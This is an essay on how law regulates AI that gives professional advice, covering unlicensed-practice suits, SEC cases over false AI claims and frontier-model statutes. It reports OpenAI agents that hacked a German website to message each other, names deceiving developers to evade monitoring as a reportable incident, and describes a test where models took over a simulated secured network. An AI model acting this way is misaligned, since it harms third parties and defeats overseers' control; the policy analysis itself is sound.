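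Courts may decide how far the older practice laws reach before legislatures do. The main case over legal advice is Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI, filed in federal court in Chicago in March 2026. According to the allegations recounted in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), Graciela Dela Torre settled a long-term disability claim in January 2024. When she asked her lawyer a year later about reopening it, he told her that the release she had signed ruled this out, and she then turned to ChatGPT. Nippon claims that ChatGPT induced her to bring a frivolous lawsuit that cost the insurer a great deal of money, as reported in *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026).

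Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract and practising law without a licence, among other things. Illinois has two statutes on unlicensed practice. Nippon relied on the Attorney Act, from the mid-1800s, which bars unlicensed persons from practising law. Kalish points out that the other statute, from 1917, seems to fit better. It bans corporations from providing legal services, which is much closer to what Nippon says OpenAI did.

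In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) summarises its position as that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law. Not being a lawyer is a weak defence, since nobody accused of unlicensed practice is one. OpenAI's stronger argument, reported in Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), is that responsibility lies with people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions. Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself, and on this view ChatGPT was a tool she used to do so, like a word processor or one of Dacey's forms. The comparison with a word processor is imperfect, though, because ChatGPT can tell users that they have a case.

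The case was still pending in October. Nippon is also an awkward plaintiff, because a licensing law exists mainly to protect the person receiving the advice, and Nippon was that person's opponent. If it wins, the people with the most reason to sue chatbot companies may be the opponents of those who rely on chatbots. There could be many of them, since Kalish cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in over 18 percent of filings by people without lawyers.

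Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit in California state court by a man who alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says he put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. No court appears to have ruled on these allegations. An injured user can often sue for negligence or over a defective product without showing that anyone practised medicine, so a licensing claim matters less in his case than in Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies.

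### England's short list of reserved legal work

In England, giving legal advice usually needs no licence, which avoids most of the argument over what counts as information and what counts as advice. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities: appearing in court for someone, conducting litigation, preparing certain property documents, probate work, notarial work and administering oaths. The Solicitors Act 1974 also makes it an offence to pretend to be a solicitor. A chatbot may therefore tell a tenant whether her landlord can keep the deposit, provided it doesn't claim to be a solicitor or conduct litigation for her.

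Garfield AI helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court, from a first reminder letter towards a hearing. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised it as the first law firm in England and Wales to provide its services through AI. The regulator said the system would ask for the client's approval before each step and would not propose case law, which language models are prone to invent. Named solicitors remain answerable for what the firm does.

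Under this arrangement, a company can sell advice freely but must be regulated when it takes over work that can lose someone a case. The weakness is that bad advice can lose a case before any reserved work begins. If a chatbot wrongly tells a worker that she has a year to claim unfair dismissal, she may miss the real deadline without ever using a regulated service.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has gone furthest in letting software do work reserved for licensed professionals. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the terms in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of drugs applied to the skin. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before it takes effect. For the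 next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample.

This permission is based on conduct, specifically which drug the system prescribes and how many patients it has treated, so Nolla could not widen it by describing the product differently. The short list also makes it unnecessary to decide where information ends and advice begins, because a prescription is easy to recognise.

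The patient thresholds are better suited to detecting common mistakes than rare ones. If the system made a serious error with one patient in a thousand, the chance that none of the first 500 patients experienced it would be about 60 percent. This is probably acceptable for acne creams, since most of the harm would be irritated skin. The same thresholds would be far too low for warfarin, because one wrong dose can kill.

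Utah regulates therapy chatbots less strictly. Its 2025 law lets them operate if they disclose that they are AI and protect users' data (Lopopolo 2026, *U.S. states are all over the map*). A company that writes a thorough safety policy and files it with the state also gets protection against claims that it practised therapy without a licence. The same app could be lawful in Utah and cost its maker $10,000 per violation in Illinois. But Utah's protection depends on a policy the company writes itself, and nothing in Lopopolo's description suggests that anyone checks the chatbot's answers the way Nolla's prescriptions are checked.

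### The access objection

The main objection to practice laws is that they take useful advice away from people who can't afford a professional. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Shastri that mental health providers are in short supply nationally and care is expensive. Someone who can't find a therapist may have no alternative to a chatbot late at night.

Mario Treto, who heads the Illinois licensing department, argued that therapy requires empathy, clinical judgement and ethical responsibility, "none of which AI can truly replicate right now". Even if he is right, he is comparing the chatbot with a good therapist, whom many users don't have. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada laws on behalf of social workers, made a better argument. He said that not everyone who feels sad needs a therapist, but that offering a bot to someone with suicidal thoughts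 because of a workforce shortage is "such a privileged position". Poorer people would be left with an untested service that richer people could avoid. Someone in crisis who has no therapist can also call the 988 crisis line for free.

A team at Dartmouth College tested a chatbot called Therabot in a randomised trial of people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. After eight weeks, those who used it had meaningfully fewer symptoms than those who did not. But humans monitored every conversation and stepped in when a reply was harmful or went against the evidence, so the trial is evidence for supervised chatbots more than for the apps now on sale. Wright said that the kind of product she thought could help was not yet on the market.

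The Illinois law led to the removal of Ash, a specialised app, but has not stopped people from using chatbots. Ash's developer complained in a message to users that the state had banned apps like Ash while leaving alone the unregulated chatbots it had meant to restrict. The complaint is self-interested but largely fair. Popular Science's *Illinois' ban on AI therapy won't stop people from asking chatbots* makes a similar point in its title. If people move from a specialised app to ChatGPT, the law has helped them only if ChatGPT is safer, and Illinois didn't require anyone to check whether it is.

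In law, the objection has to reckon with Dela Torre, who had a lawyer and, if the allegations are true, a correct answer from him. A chatbot that encouraged her did not fill a gap in access. But most people who go to court alone have no lawyer's answer to ignore, and for them a rough explanation of a summons may prevent a judgment by default. (Whether a state may restrict advice that consists only of words is also a constitutional question, which *Chiles v. Salazar*, a Supreme Court case about talk therapy, bears on directly.)

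The objection is strongest against rules like New York's original bill, which didn't distinguish a warning about warfarin from a prescription for it. It is much weaker against reserving a few acts where mistakes can do serious harm, as England does, or against Utah's staged supervision, which makes a new service available. Illinois's ban falls in between. The state could reasonably keep it and still let a careful developer earn an exception, but Nicholas Jacobson, whose lab ran the Therabot trial, noted that Illinois offers no clear way to submit evidence that an app is safe and effective.

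## Investment advice: rules on titles and rules on the service

American securities law regulates both the services firms provide and the claims they make. Anyone who sells personal investment advice is an investment adviser, with an adviser's legal duties, whatever they call themselves. Other rules limit the titles firms may use and what they may claim about their AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces all of these rules.

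### Who counts as an adviser

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an adviser as someone who is in the business of advising others, for compensation, about the value of securities or about buying and selling them. Securities include shares, bonds and funds, so advice to pay off a credit card before investing falls outside the Act.

An adviser owes clients a fiduciary duty to act in their best interest. *AI in the Financial System* (2026), a guide by the law firm KJK, explains that advisers must fit their advice to the client's goals and disclose conflicts of interest, and that these duties stay the same when software produces the advice. Advisers registered with the SEC must also follow its Marketing Rule, which bans false statements of material fact in advertisements.

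The Act excludes publishers of any "bona fide" newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The leading case on this exclusion is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe ran an advisory firm until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration because of his convictions, one of them for misappropriating a client's money. He kept selling a newsletter that recommended particular shares, and the SEC sued to stop him. An appeals court agreed with the SEC and compared Lowe to a disbarred lawyer selling legal advice.

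The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that Congress had meant to regulate personalised advice, so Lowe's newsletters qualified for the exclusion as long as his communications with subscribers stayed "entirely impersonal". His convictions didn't matter, because "bona fide" describes the publication, not the publisher. Lowe had also advertised a telephone hotline, but a lower court had barred him from advising subscribers individually, and he didn't contest the ban on a hotline for personal advice. He could therefore keep recommending shares in his newsletters but couldn't give subscribers individual advice by phone.

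### Three products under the test

Suppose an automated adviser asks customers about their income and tolerance for losses, chooses funds for them and trades on their behalf for an annual fee. It meets all three parts of the test. The Supreme Court noted that the SEC had not shown that Lowe controlled subscribers' money, made decisions about their portfolios or dealt with them individually about investments. The automated adviser does all of these things, and its owner couldn't avoid the Act by calling it a "savings tool".

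A trading-signal app that sends all its paying subscribers the same alerts to buy or sell particular shares also meets the basic definition, so its status depends on the exclusion. The alerts are impersonal, which helps. But the Court said the exclusion doesn't cover bulletins issued "from time to time" in response to market events, and it found no sign that Lowe had timed his newsletters that way. Timing is the whole point of a signal app. Its maker could argue that alerts sent every trading day are regular, but that argument would fail if the app adjusted them to each user's holdings. (If the signals covered only cryptocurrencies that aren't securities, the Act wouldn't apply.)

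The general chatbot is the hardest case. Suppose a 58-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she has $80,000 in savings and wants to retire at 65. It recommends putting $50,000 into a named share fund and the rest into a named bond fund. This is advice about securities, tailored to her and sent to nobody else, so the publisher exclusion fits it poorly. If she pays for a subscription, the company can argue that she is paying for a general tool rather than investment advice.

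The company might also deny that giving such advice is its business. SEC staff said in 1987 that a person can meet this part of the test by holding themselves out as giving investment advice, by charging separately for it, or by giving specific advice more than rarely. Unlike holding out, the last of these depends on conduct rather than claims, so a chatbot that gives such advice every day would seem to meet it even if its maker never mentions investing. No court appears to have decided this, and a judge might hesitate to treat a chatbot subscription as the fiduciary relationship that the Court described in *Lowe*.

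### "Not financial advice"

Many apps and social media accounts add "not financial advice" to their recommendations. This disclaimer has no legal benefit for the owner of the automated adviser, who is legally an adviser because of what the service does for pay. The Act also voids any term that makes clients waive its protections.

A disclaimer can even lead to charges against an adviser. The SEC objects to certain "hedge clauses", contract terms that purport to limit an adviser's liability, because they may lead clients to think they have given up rights they still have. It charged the adviser Global Predictions with using an impermissible hedge clause and making false claims about AI.

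The "not financial advice" disclaimer matters more when a firm's claims are part of the test. It is some evidence that the chatbot company doesn't hold itself out as giving investment advice, though it doesn't change how often the chatbot gives specific advice. It may also help a newsletter publisher show that a general recommendation wasn't meant for any particular reader. But if the chatbot includes the disclaimer and then tells the woman how to divide her $80,000, the advice contradicts the disclaimer, and a court would have good reason to ignore the disclaimer.

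### Brokers who call themselves advisers

Broker-dealers trade securities for customers or for themselves, and many also recommend investments. The Advisers Act excludes them if their advice is only incidental to that business and they receive no special compensation for it. Since June 2020 a separate rule, Regulation Best Interest, has required brokers to act in the customer's best interest whenever they recommend a security to an ordinary investor. This duty applies whatever title the broker uses.

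The SEC also limited titles when it adopted the regulation in 2019. It said that brokers who use "adviser" or "advisor" in a name or title, but are not also investment advisers or working for one, would be presumed to violate their duty to tell customers in what capacity they are acting. It made exceptions for other regulated roles, such as advising towns on bond issues. The limit covers only that word, so a broker can still use the title "financial consultant" or "wealth manager". Unregistered practitioners in Britain similarly moved to variants of reserved titles.

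Investors were confused about these titles long before the rule. Hung, Clancy and colleagues at the RAND Corporation surveyed 654 people across the United States and held six focus groups for *Investment Advisers and Broker-Dealers* (2008), a study commissioned by the SEC. They found that many participants didn't understand how brokers and advisers differed in their duties, titles, services or fees. Participants partly blamed the dozens of titles in use, including "financial advisor" and "financial consultant". Most were still satisfied with their own financial professional.

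Participants in a RAND study were still confused by the titles after reading fact sheets explaining the difference between brokers and investment advisers, according to a passage from the full report quoted by the Institute for the Fiduciary Standard (2019). A plainer title may work better. Lach, Flynn and Kelly (2019), in *Brokers or Investment Advisers?*, found that people were better at identifying a broker's responsibilities when the title was "investment sales representative" than when it was a title like "financial advisor". A rule requiring a descriptive title might therefore inform investors more than one that only bans a word, though brokers would surely oppose it.

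The SEC also requires brokers and advisers to give ordinary investors a "relationship summary", a short document about their services, fees, conflicts of interest and legal duties. RAND tested a draft in 2018. According to the SEC, the test combined a nationally representative online survey with in-depth interviews in Denver and Pittsburgh. InvestmentNews' *SEC tests show investors don’t understand disclosure form for brokers, advisers* reports that nearly 90 percent of the 1,816 people surveyed said the form would help them make informed decisions, but the testing showed that investors did not understand it.

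The 90 percent figure measures whether people liked the form. The Investment Adviser Association pointed out that the survey wasn't designed to test comprehension objectively, and that RAND hadn't tried any alternative wording. The Consumer Federation of America noted a "significant discrepancy" between the survey and the interviews. It had also joined AARP and a coalition of financial planners in commissioning tests from Kleimann Communications Group, which found that the draft confused investors and might even mislead them (Consumer Federation of America, 2018). These groups wanted the SEC to change its proposal, but RAND's interviews also suggested that the draft confused investors. The SEC revised the form before adopting it in 2019, so these results don't directly apply to the version investors now receive.

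### False claims about AI

The SEC also pursues AI washing, both by advisers selling services to clients and by companies selling shares to investors. Its main cases concern these claims:

| Company | What it claimed | What the SEC found or alleged | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (2024) | Its AI used clients' data to pick investments | It had no such capability | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions (2024) | "First regulated AI financial advisor"; expert AI forecasts | Both claims were false or misleading | $175,000 |
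| Presto Automation (2025) | Its voice AI eliminated human order-taking | Workers abroad entered most orders | Order to stop violations; no penalty |
| Nate (2025) | Its app used AI to complete purchases without human involvement | Contract workers entered many orders by hand | Case against founder pending in mid-2026 |
| GenesisAI (2026) | Revenue of up to $250 million; a customer waitlist | Projections had no reasonable basis; no waitlist existed | Founder pays $100,000 plus interest |

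Delphia and Global Predictions, both registered advisers, settled with the SEC (2024) without admitting or denying its findings. Neither settlement required the company to change its service. Delphia had told clients for about four years that it used machine learning to analyse their data. Velikodny (2026) reports in *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* that Delphia admitted during an SEC examination that it had not developed this capability. Delphia could comply by deleting the claim, without building the AI.

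Global Predictions couldn't produce documents to support its claim to be the "first regulated" AI adviser, according to The 40 Act Blog's *SEC Settles Charges with Advisers for Marketing Rule Violations*. Like the FTC's evidence test, the Marketing Rule requires firms to be able to support their claims. But both firms still owed their clients a fiduciary duty, so their services remained regulated after the advertisements were corrected, unlike DoNotPay's, which was left largely unregulated.

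A third case from 2024 had heavier consequences for the people running the business. The 40 Act Blog (2024) describes charges against an adviser, its parent company and two individuals over claims that the adviser used AI for automated trading. BCLP, a law firm, reports that one of the individuals, Liptz, agreed to pay more than $460,000 in total and accepted an industry bar, with the right to reapply after five years. The bar protects future clients more directly than a corrected website would.

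Presto sold voice ordering to drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), all of Presto's units ran on another company's technology until September 2022. Presto then introduced its own version, in which workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order. The company told investors that more than 95 percent of orders needed no intervention, but this counted only interventions by restaurant staff. In January 2023 an executive objected internally that the "AI is doing NONE of the work".

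Presto corrected its statements only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. By then it was piloting a better version, which still needed a worker to enter about 70 percent of orders. The SEC (2025) said it imposed no penalty because of Presto's cooperation and efforts to put things right. Ropes & Gray (2025) also cite Presto's financial condition.

The SEC is suing Albert Saniger, founder of the now-collapsed shopping app company Nate, for allegedly raising over $42 million with false claims about the app. It seeks remedies including repayment, penalties and a ban on serving as a company officer or director (*Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger*, 2025). Prosecutors have also charged him with fraud, alleging that the app's automation rate was "effectively zero". He has pleaded not guilty. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* calls the Nate case the first over AI disclosures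 to head towards trial instead of settling.

The complaint that claim-based rules leave the product unchanged has little force in the Presto and Nate cases, because telling investors the truth fixes most of the harm to them. A drive-through customer gets the same burger whether software or a worker in Manila takes the order. The difference is large for an investor, because a company that needs more workers for every new restaurant is worth less than one that only needs more computing power.

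The newer cases are less about what AI can do. GenesisAI raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors for a marketplace in AI products, and the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) mostly concerns the company's business prospects. The SEC also won default judgments in 2026 against two purported advisers with "AI" in their names. In one, the SEC's *AI Financial Education Foundation Ltd* (2026), the firm had claimed to manage $10 million from an office near Denver, but the office's occupant had never heard of it. The court ordered the firm to pay $1,182,254, far more than Delphia paid, but the firm never appeared in court and may not pay.

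Regulation of the service has moved more slowly. KJK notes that in June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposed rule on conflicts of interest in software that predicts or steers investors' behaviour. SEC examiners still plan to check in 2026 whether firms describe their AI accurately and supervise its use in trading.

### AI risks in company reports

Public companies must also tell investors about important risks to their business. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual filings by US companies and found that the share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024. They then read the AI passages from 50 companies and found that broad boilerplate was common, but they didn't measure how common.

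Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify passages from 9,821 annual reports by UK companies. In 2025, 41.2 percent of reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3 percent of all reports had disclosures that the model rated as substantive, meaning they described how the risk arises and gave specifics such as controls or targets. Only about 11 percent of the reports that mentioned AI risk were pure boilerplate. Most fell in between, with statements such as "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations", which name a problem without describing the company's response.

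The results suggest that most AI risk disclosures are better described as "vague" than as "boilerplate", though the line between these categories is a matter of judgement. The share of reports mentioning AI risk that make substantive disclosures has stayed near 10 percent since 2023, so specific disclosures have increased along with vague ones.

Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, found a similar pattern in what large US companies say about using AI. From 2017–2022 to 2023–2025, passages describing actual use became 3.3 times as frequent, but their share of all AI passages fell from about 26 to 13 percent. Investors now have more information about how companies use AI, but they have to find it among a much larger volume of general statements about AI.

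These studies examine what companies write, not how they manage AI. Jaworski and Sutton suggest that companies may be vague because they lack good risk management, or because details could expose them to lawsuits. A newer British requirement may help distinguish between these explanations. For financial years starting in 2026, boards that follow the UK's corporate governance code must declare whether their most important internal controls worked. A board has to check its own controls to make that declaration honestly, whereas it could copy a paragraph about AI risk from another company's report.

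## Frontier models: rules triggered by computing power and tested abilities

Medical device law and securities law each start from a product or service with a specific purpose, such as detecting strokes or recommending shares. A frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability available at the time, has no such specific purpose. The same model can write a wedding speech, explain a blood test and break into a company's network. No maker advertises its model for breaking into networks, so a rule that depends on a product's stated purpose would miss the use that worries governments most.

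Legislators have instead defined these models partly by their lack of a single purpose. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, covers only "foundation models", which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. Thousands of harmless models fit that description, so the bill also uses the computing power that went into a model and the size of the company behind it to identify the few that could do great damage. California's law already uses similar criteria.

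### Computing power as a stand-in for ability

Developers train a language model by having it process text and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Laws measure this computation in arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. The model's provider must then test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

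California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, in SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The New York law doesn't cover companies that only build on another company's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If a clinic's website has a chatbot built on OpenAI's model, the law's duties fall on OpenAI, whereas New York's original S7263 placed responsibility on the clinic.

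A compute trigger has practical advantages. The developer knows the figure before it releases the model, and can't change it by rewriting a web page. The trigger also avoids the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan raised, of giving developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities.

The usual estimate of training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes. For each token, each parameter takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

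6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is almost four times the EU's line but well short of California's.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model five months later. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, so the formula uses the smaller number. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the result is about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of Llama's total. The EU's presumption therefore covered Llama but not V3, even though V3 beat Llama on most of the benchmarks used to compare them in DeepSeek's own technical report.

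Both models are now far behind the frontier, but the problem grows as methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 a little over two years from now. Training compute also leaves out the computing a model uses when it answers. A model can do things in an hour that it can't do in ten seconds, with no change in its training total.

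Legislators have tried to keep the computing thresholds useful. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training run. The European Commission can designate a model below the EU's threshold based on criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users, so it could have designated V3. California has told its technology department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, though the legislature would have to adopt them.

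The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets a Commerce Department official "increase" the compute threshold but not lower it, even though the official must consider advances in the efficiency of algorithms, which are a reason to lower it. Any change the official made to the threshold could therefore only remove models from the law's coverage.

### Revenue and spending

California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York originally used a spending test, which Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Legislators replaced it with California's revenue test before the law took effect.

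| Law or bill | Models covered | Developers with the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 operations, or Commission designation | Any provider of such a model |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million a year |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million a year |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Above 10^26 | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |

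A revenue test spares start-ups and university labs from paperwork, but low sales don't make a model safer. Suppose a laboratory raises $10 billion from investors, trains a model above every computing threshold in the table and keeps it for its own research. With no revenue, the laboratory would not be a "large" developer under any of the three American texts, so it would not have to publish a safety framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan's preferred trigger, annual spending on AI research and development, would cover it. The FRONTIER Act also has a spending test, but it covers only companies that meet the revenue test as well.

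### How a published promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 applies to developers based on computing power, but many of its rules govern what those developers say. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses its models for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, secures its systems and governs itself. When it releases a model, it must also publish the results of its risk assessments and disclose whether outsiders took part. About every three months, it must send the state its assessments of the risk from using its models internally, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

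"Catastrophic risk" here covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property, in which a model has, for example, given expert help with a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. It doesn't cover bad advice about warfarin, even if many people receive it.

A company first decides which abilities would be dangerous and what it will do if a model has them, and publishes these commitments in a framework. The law then requires the company to follow its framework, so breaking a commitment is a violation even if nobody was deceived. A false statement about whether the company is following the framework is a separate violation. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The company may change its commitments, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of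 any material change.

This goes further than the FTC's approach to DoNotPay, which could stop promising lawyer-quality work and carry on. A large developer in California has to publish some promise about catastrophic risk. But the company writes the promise, and that creates an obvious temptation. Compare two sentences that a framework might contain:

- "We will not release a model that can break into a hardened company network unaided until an outside tester has failed to get past its safeguards."
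- "We will take appropriate steps to manage cyber risk before release."

An investigator could prove a breach of the first sentence with one test report and a release date. To prove a breach of the second, the investigator would have to persuade a court that the company's steps were not "appropriate", and the best-informed witnesses would be the company's own engineers. A lawyer who cared only about limiting liability would therefore choose the second sentence.

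The ban on false statements has a similar effect. A reader's comment under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that it gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. That worry is reasonable for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary, but weaker for the required documents, since a large developer can't lawfully leave out its risk assessments. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators also exempted statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest forecast that turns out wrong should be safe.

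The same round of amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For the smallest company in the top tier, the new maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. New York made a similar cut, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A company is unlikely to hold back a model worth billions over a fine this small. It may worry more about a public finding that it broke a safety promise.

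Vague promises probably lose developers some sales too, since hospitals and banks ask about safety before they buy. But SB 53 does little to make promises specific. The FRONTIER Act would do more. Under the July text, the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, and a third party with no financial interest in the developer would audit compliance every year.

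A compliance audit checks only whether a company kept its promises, so a company that promised little can pass easily. For the very largest developers, the bill therefore adds a second check, in which a licensed private verifier assesses whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. The standard for "adequate" is loose because it requires only that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure cancer could use that standard to justify a great deal of risk.

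### What developers have to report

The laws also differ on which failures a developer must disclose, and these rules depend on what a model has actually done. In May 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hacked into a German website and used it as a message board for one another. Reuters found that OpenAI officials learned of the incident weeks before it became public and "kept it under wraps" (quoted in Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

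SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the incident. Under that law, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury (Mayer Brown, 2025), and nobody was hurt. OpenAI would also have had to report it if the agents had deceived the company to evade its monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. The July FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control of such model" without requiring injury, so the same incident would be much more likely to count.

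Even that definition leaves room for argument about when a developer has lost control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a discouraging precedent. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies to report cyber incidents, and four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents it covers.

### Four federal proposals

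The FRONTIER Act was one of four federal proposals on frontier AI before Congress in late 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Three House members, one of them a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

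| Proposal | Trigger | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Computing power and company size (July text) | Publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for audits |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Get government approval first |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models; for liability, a model's unintended acts against others | Admit government evaluators; answer for the damage |
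| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, or listed "precursor" traits | Ban |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the first three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. That is a change for the FRONTIER Act, whose July version would have displaced state law on three functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

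The bills differ most in who has to act before a dangerous model goes on sale. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer must wait for permission, so a slow, undecided or understaffed regulator delays the release. Under the FRONTIER Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the least prescriptive, the developer can normally go ahead unless the government intervenes, so an understaffed regulator would miss problems.

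The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating conduct. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The owner of the hacked German website, or of an American one in the same position, could therefore have a claim without showing how much computing power the model used or what OpenAI had promised. The bill would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Jacobs said the aim was for safety never to depend "on a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long time at the current pace of AI development.

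The Sanders and Casar bill relies most heavily on what a system can do. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and also systems with listed "precursor" traits, presumably because a ban that began only at superintelligence might come too late. Including these traits broadens the bill, and the libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that it covers systems already in use.

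Banning a trait also raises a timing problem, because nobody can test for the trait until the model is trained. A developer might break the law by accident and find out afterwards. The bill's other main measure, a pause on advanced AI development, would do more to prevent that. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This ban would be easier to apply in advance, because a company knows whether it is using a model to design its successor. But it would be hard to say how much help from AI is too much, since engineers already use it to write most of their code.

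None of the four is likely to pass in its present form. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the FRONTIER Act in committee. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors must then reintroduce any bill that hasn't become law.

### From a test result to a legal finding

All four proposals would need somebody to decide what a model can do, and a recent British test shows how many choices that involves. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. This one imitated a well-secured company and had no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run, and did original security research along the way. The median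 cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

OpenAI had rated both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk, the top level in its own safety framework. The institute concluded that the result supports the rating. In the framework's April 2025 version, a model could reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. The test measures that ability almost directly.

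The test left out some obstacles a real attacker would face. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, nobody defended the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Switching off safeguards is right for measuring ability, because it shows what someone could do after stealing the model or getting round its restrictions, but it shows little about what an ordinary customer can do. The absence of defenders matters more, since real companies employ people to notice intruders. A developer contesting a ban would raise the setup error at the hearing, and a regulator would want to repeat the test without it.

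The institute's report doesn't itself restrict either model, so someone has to decide what follows from the result. In California, that depends on OpenAI's own framework. The April 2025 version committed the company to stop developing any model rated Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Under SB 53, the attorney general can hold OpenAI to whatever version is in force, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, assigned the rating and chose the consequences. The MONITOR Act would give the final decision to the government.

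Government testing is not enough if the tester lacks time or power. OpenAI has proposed a federal scheme in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would have to evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

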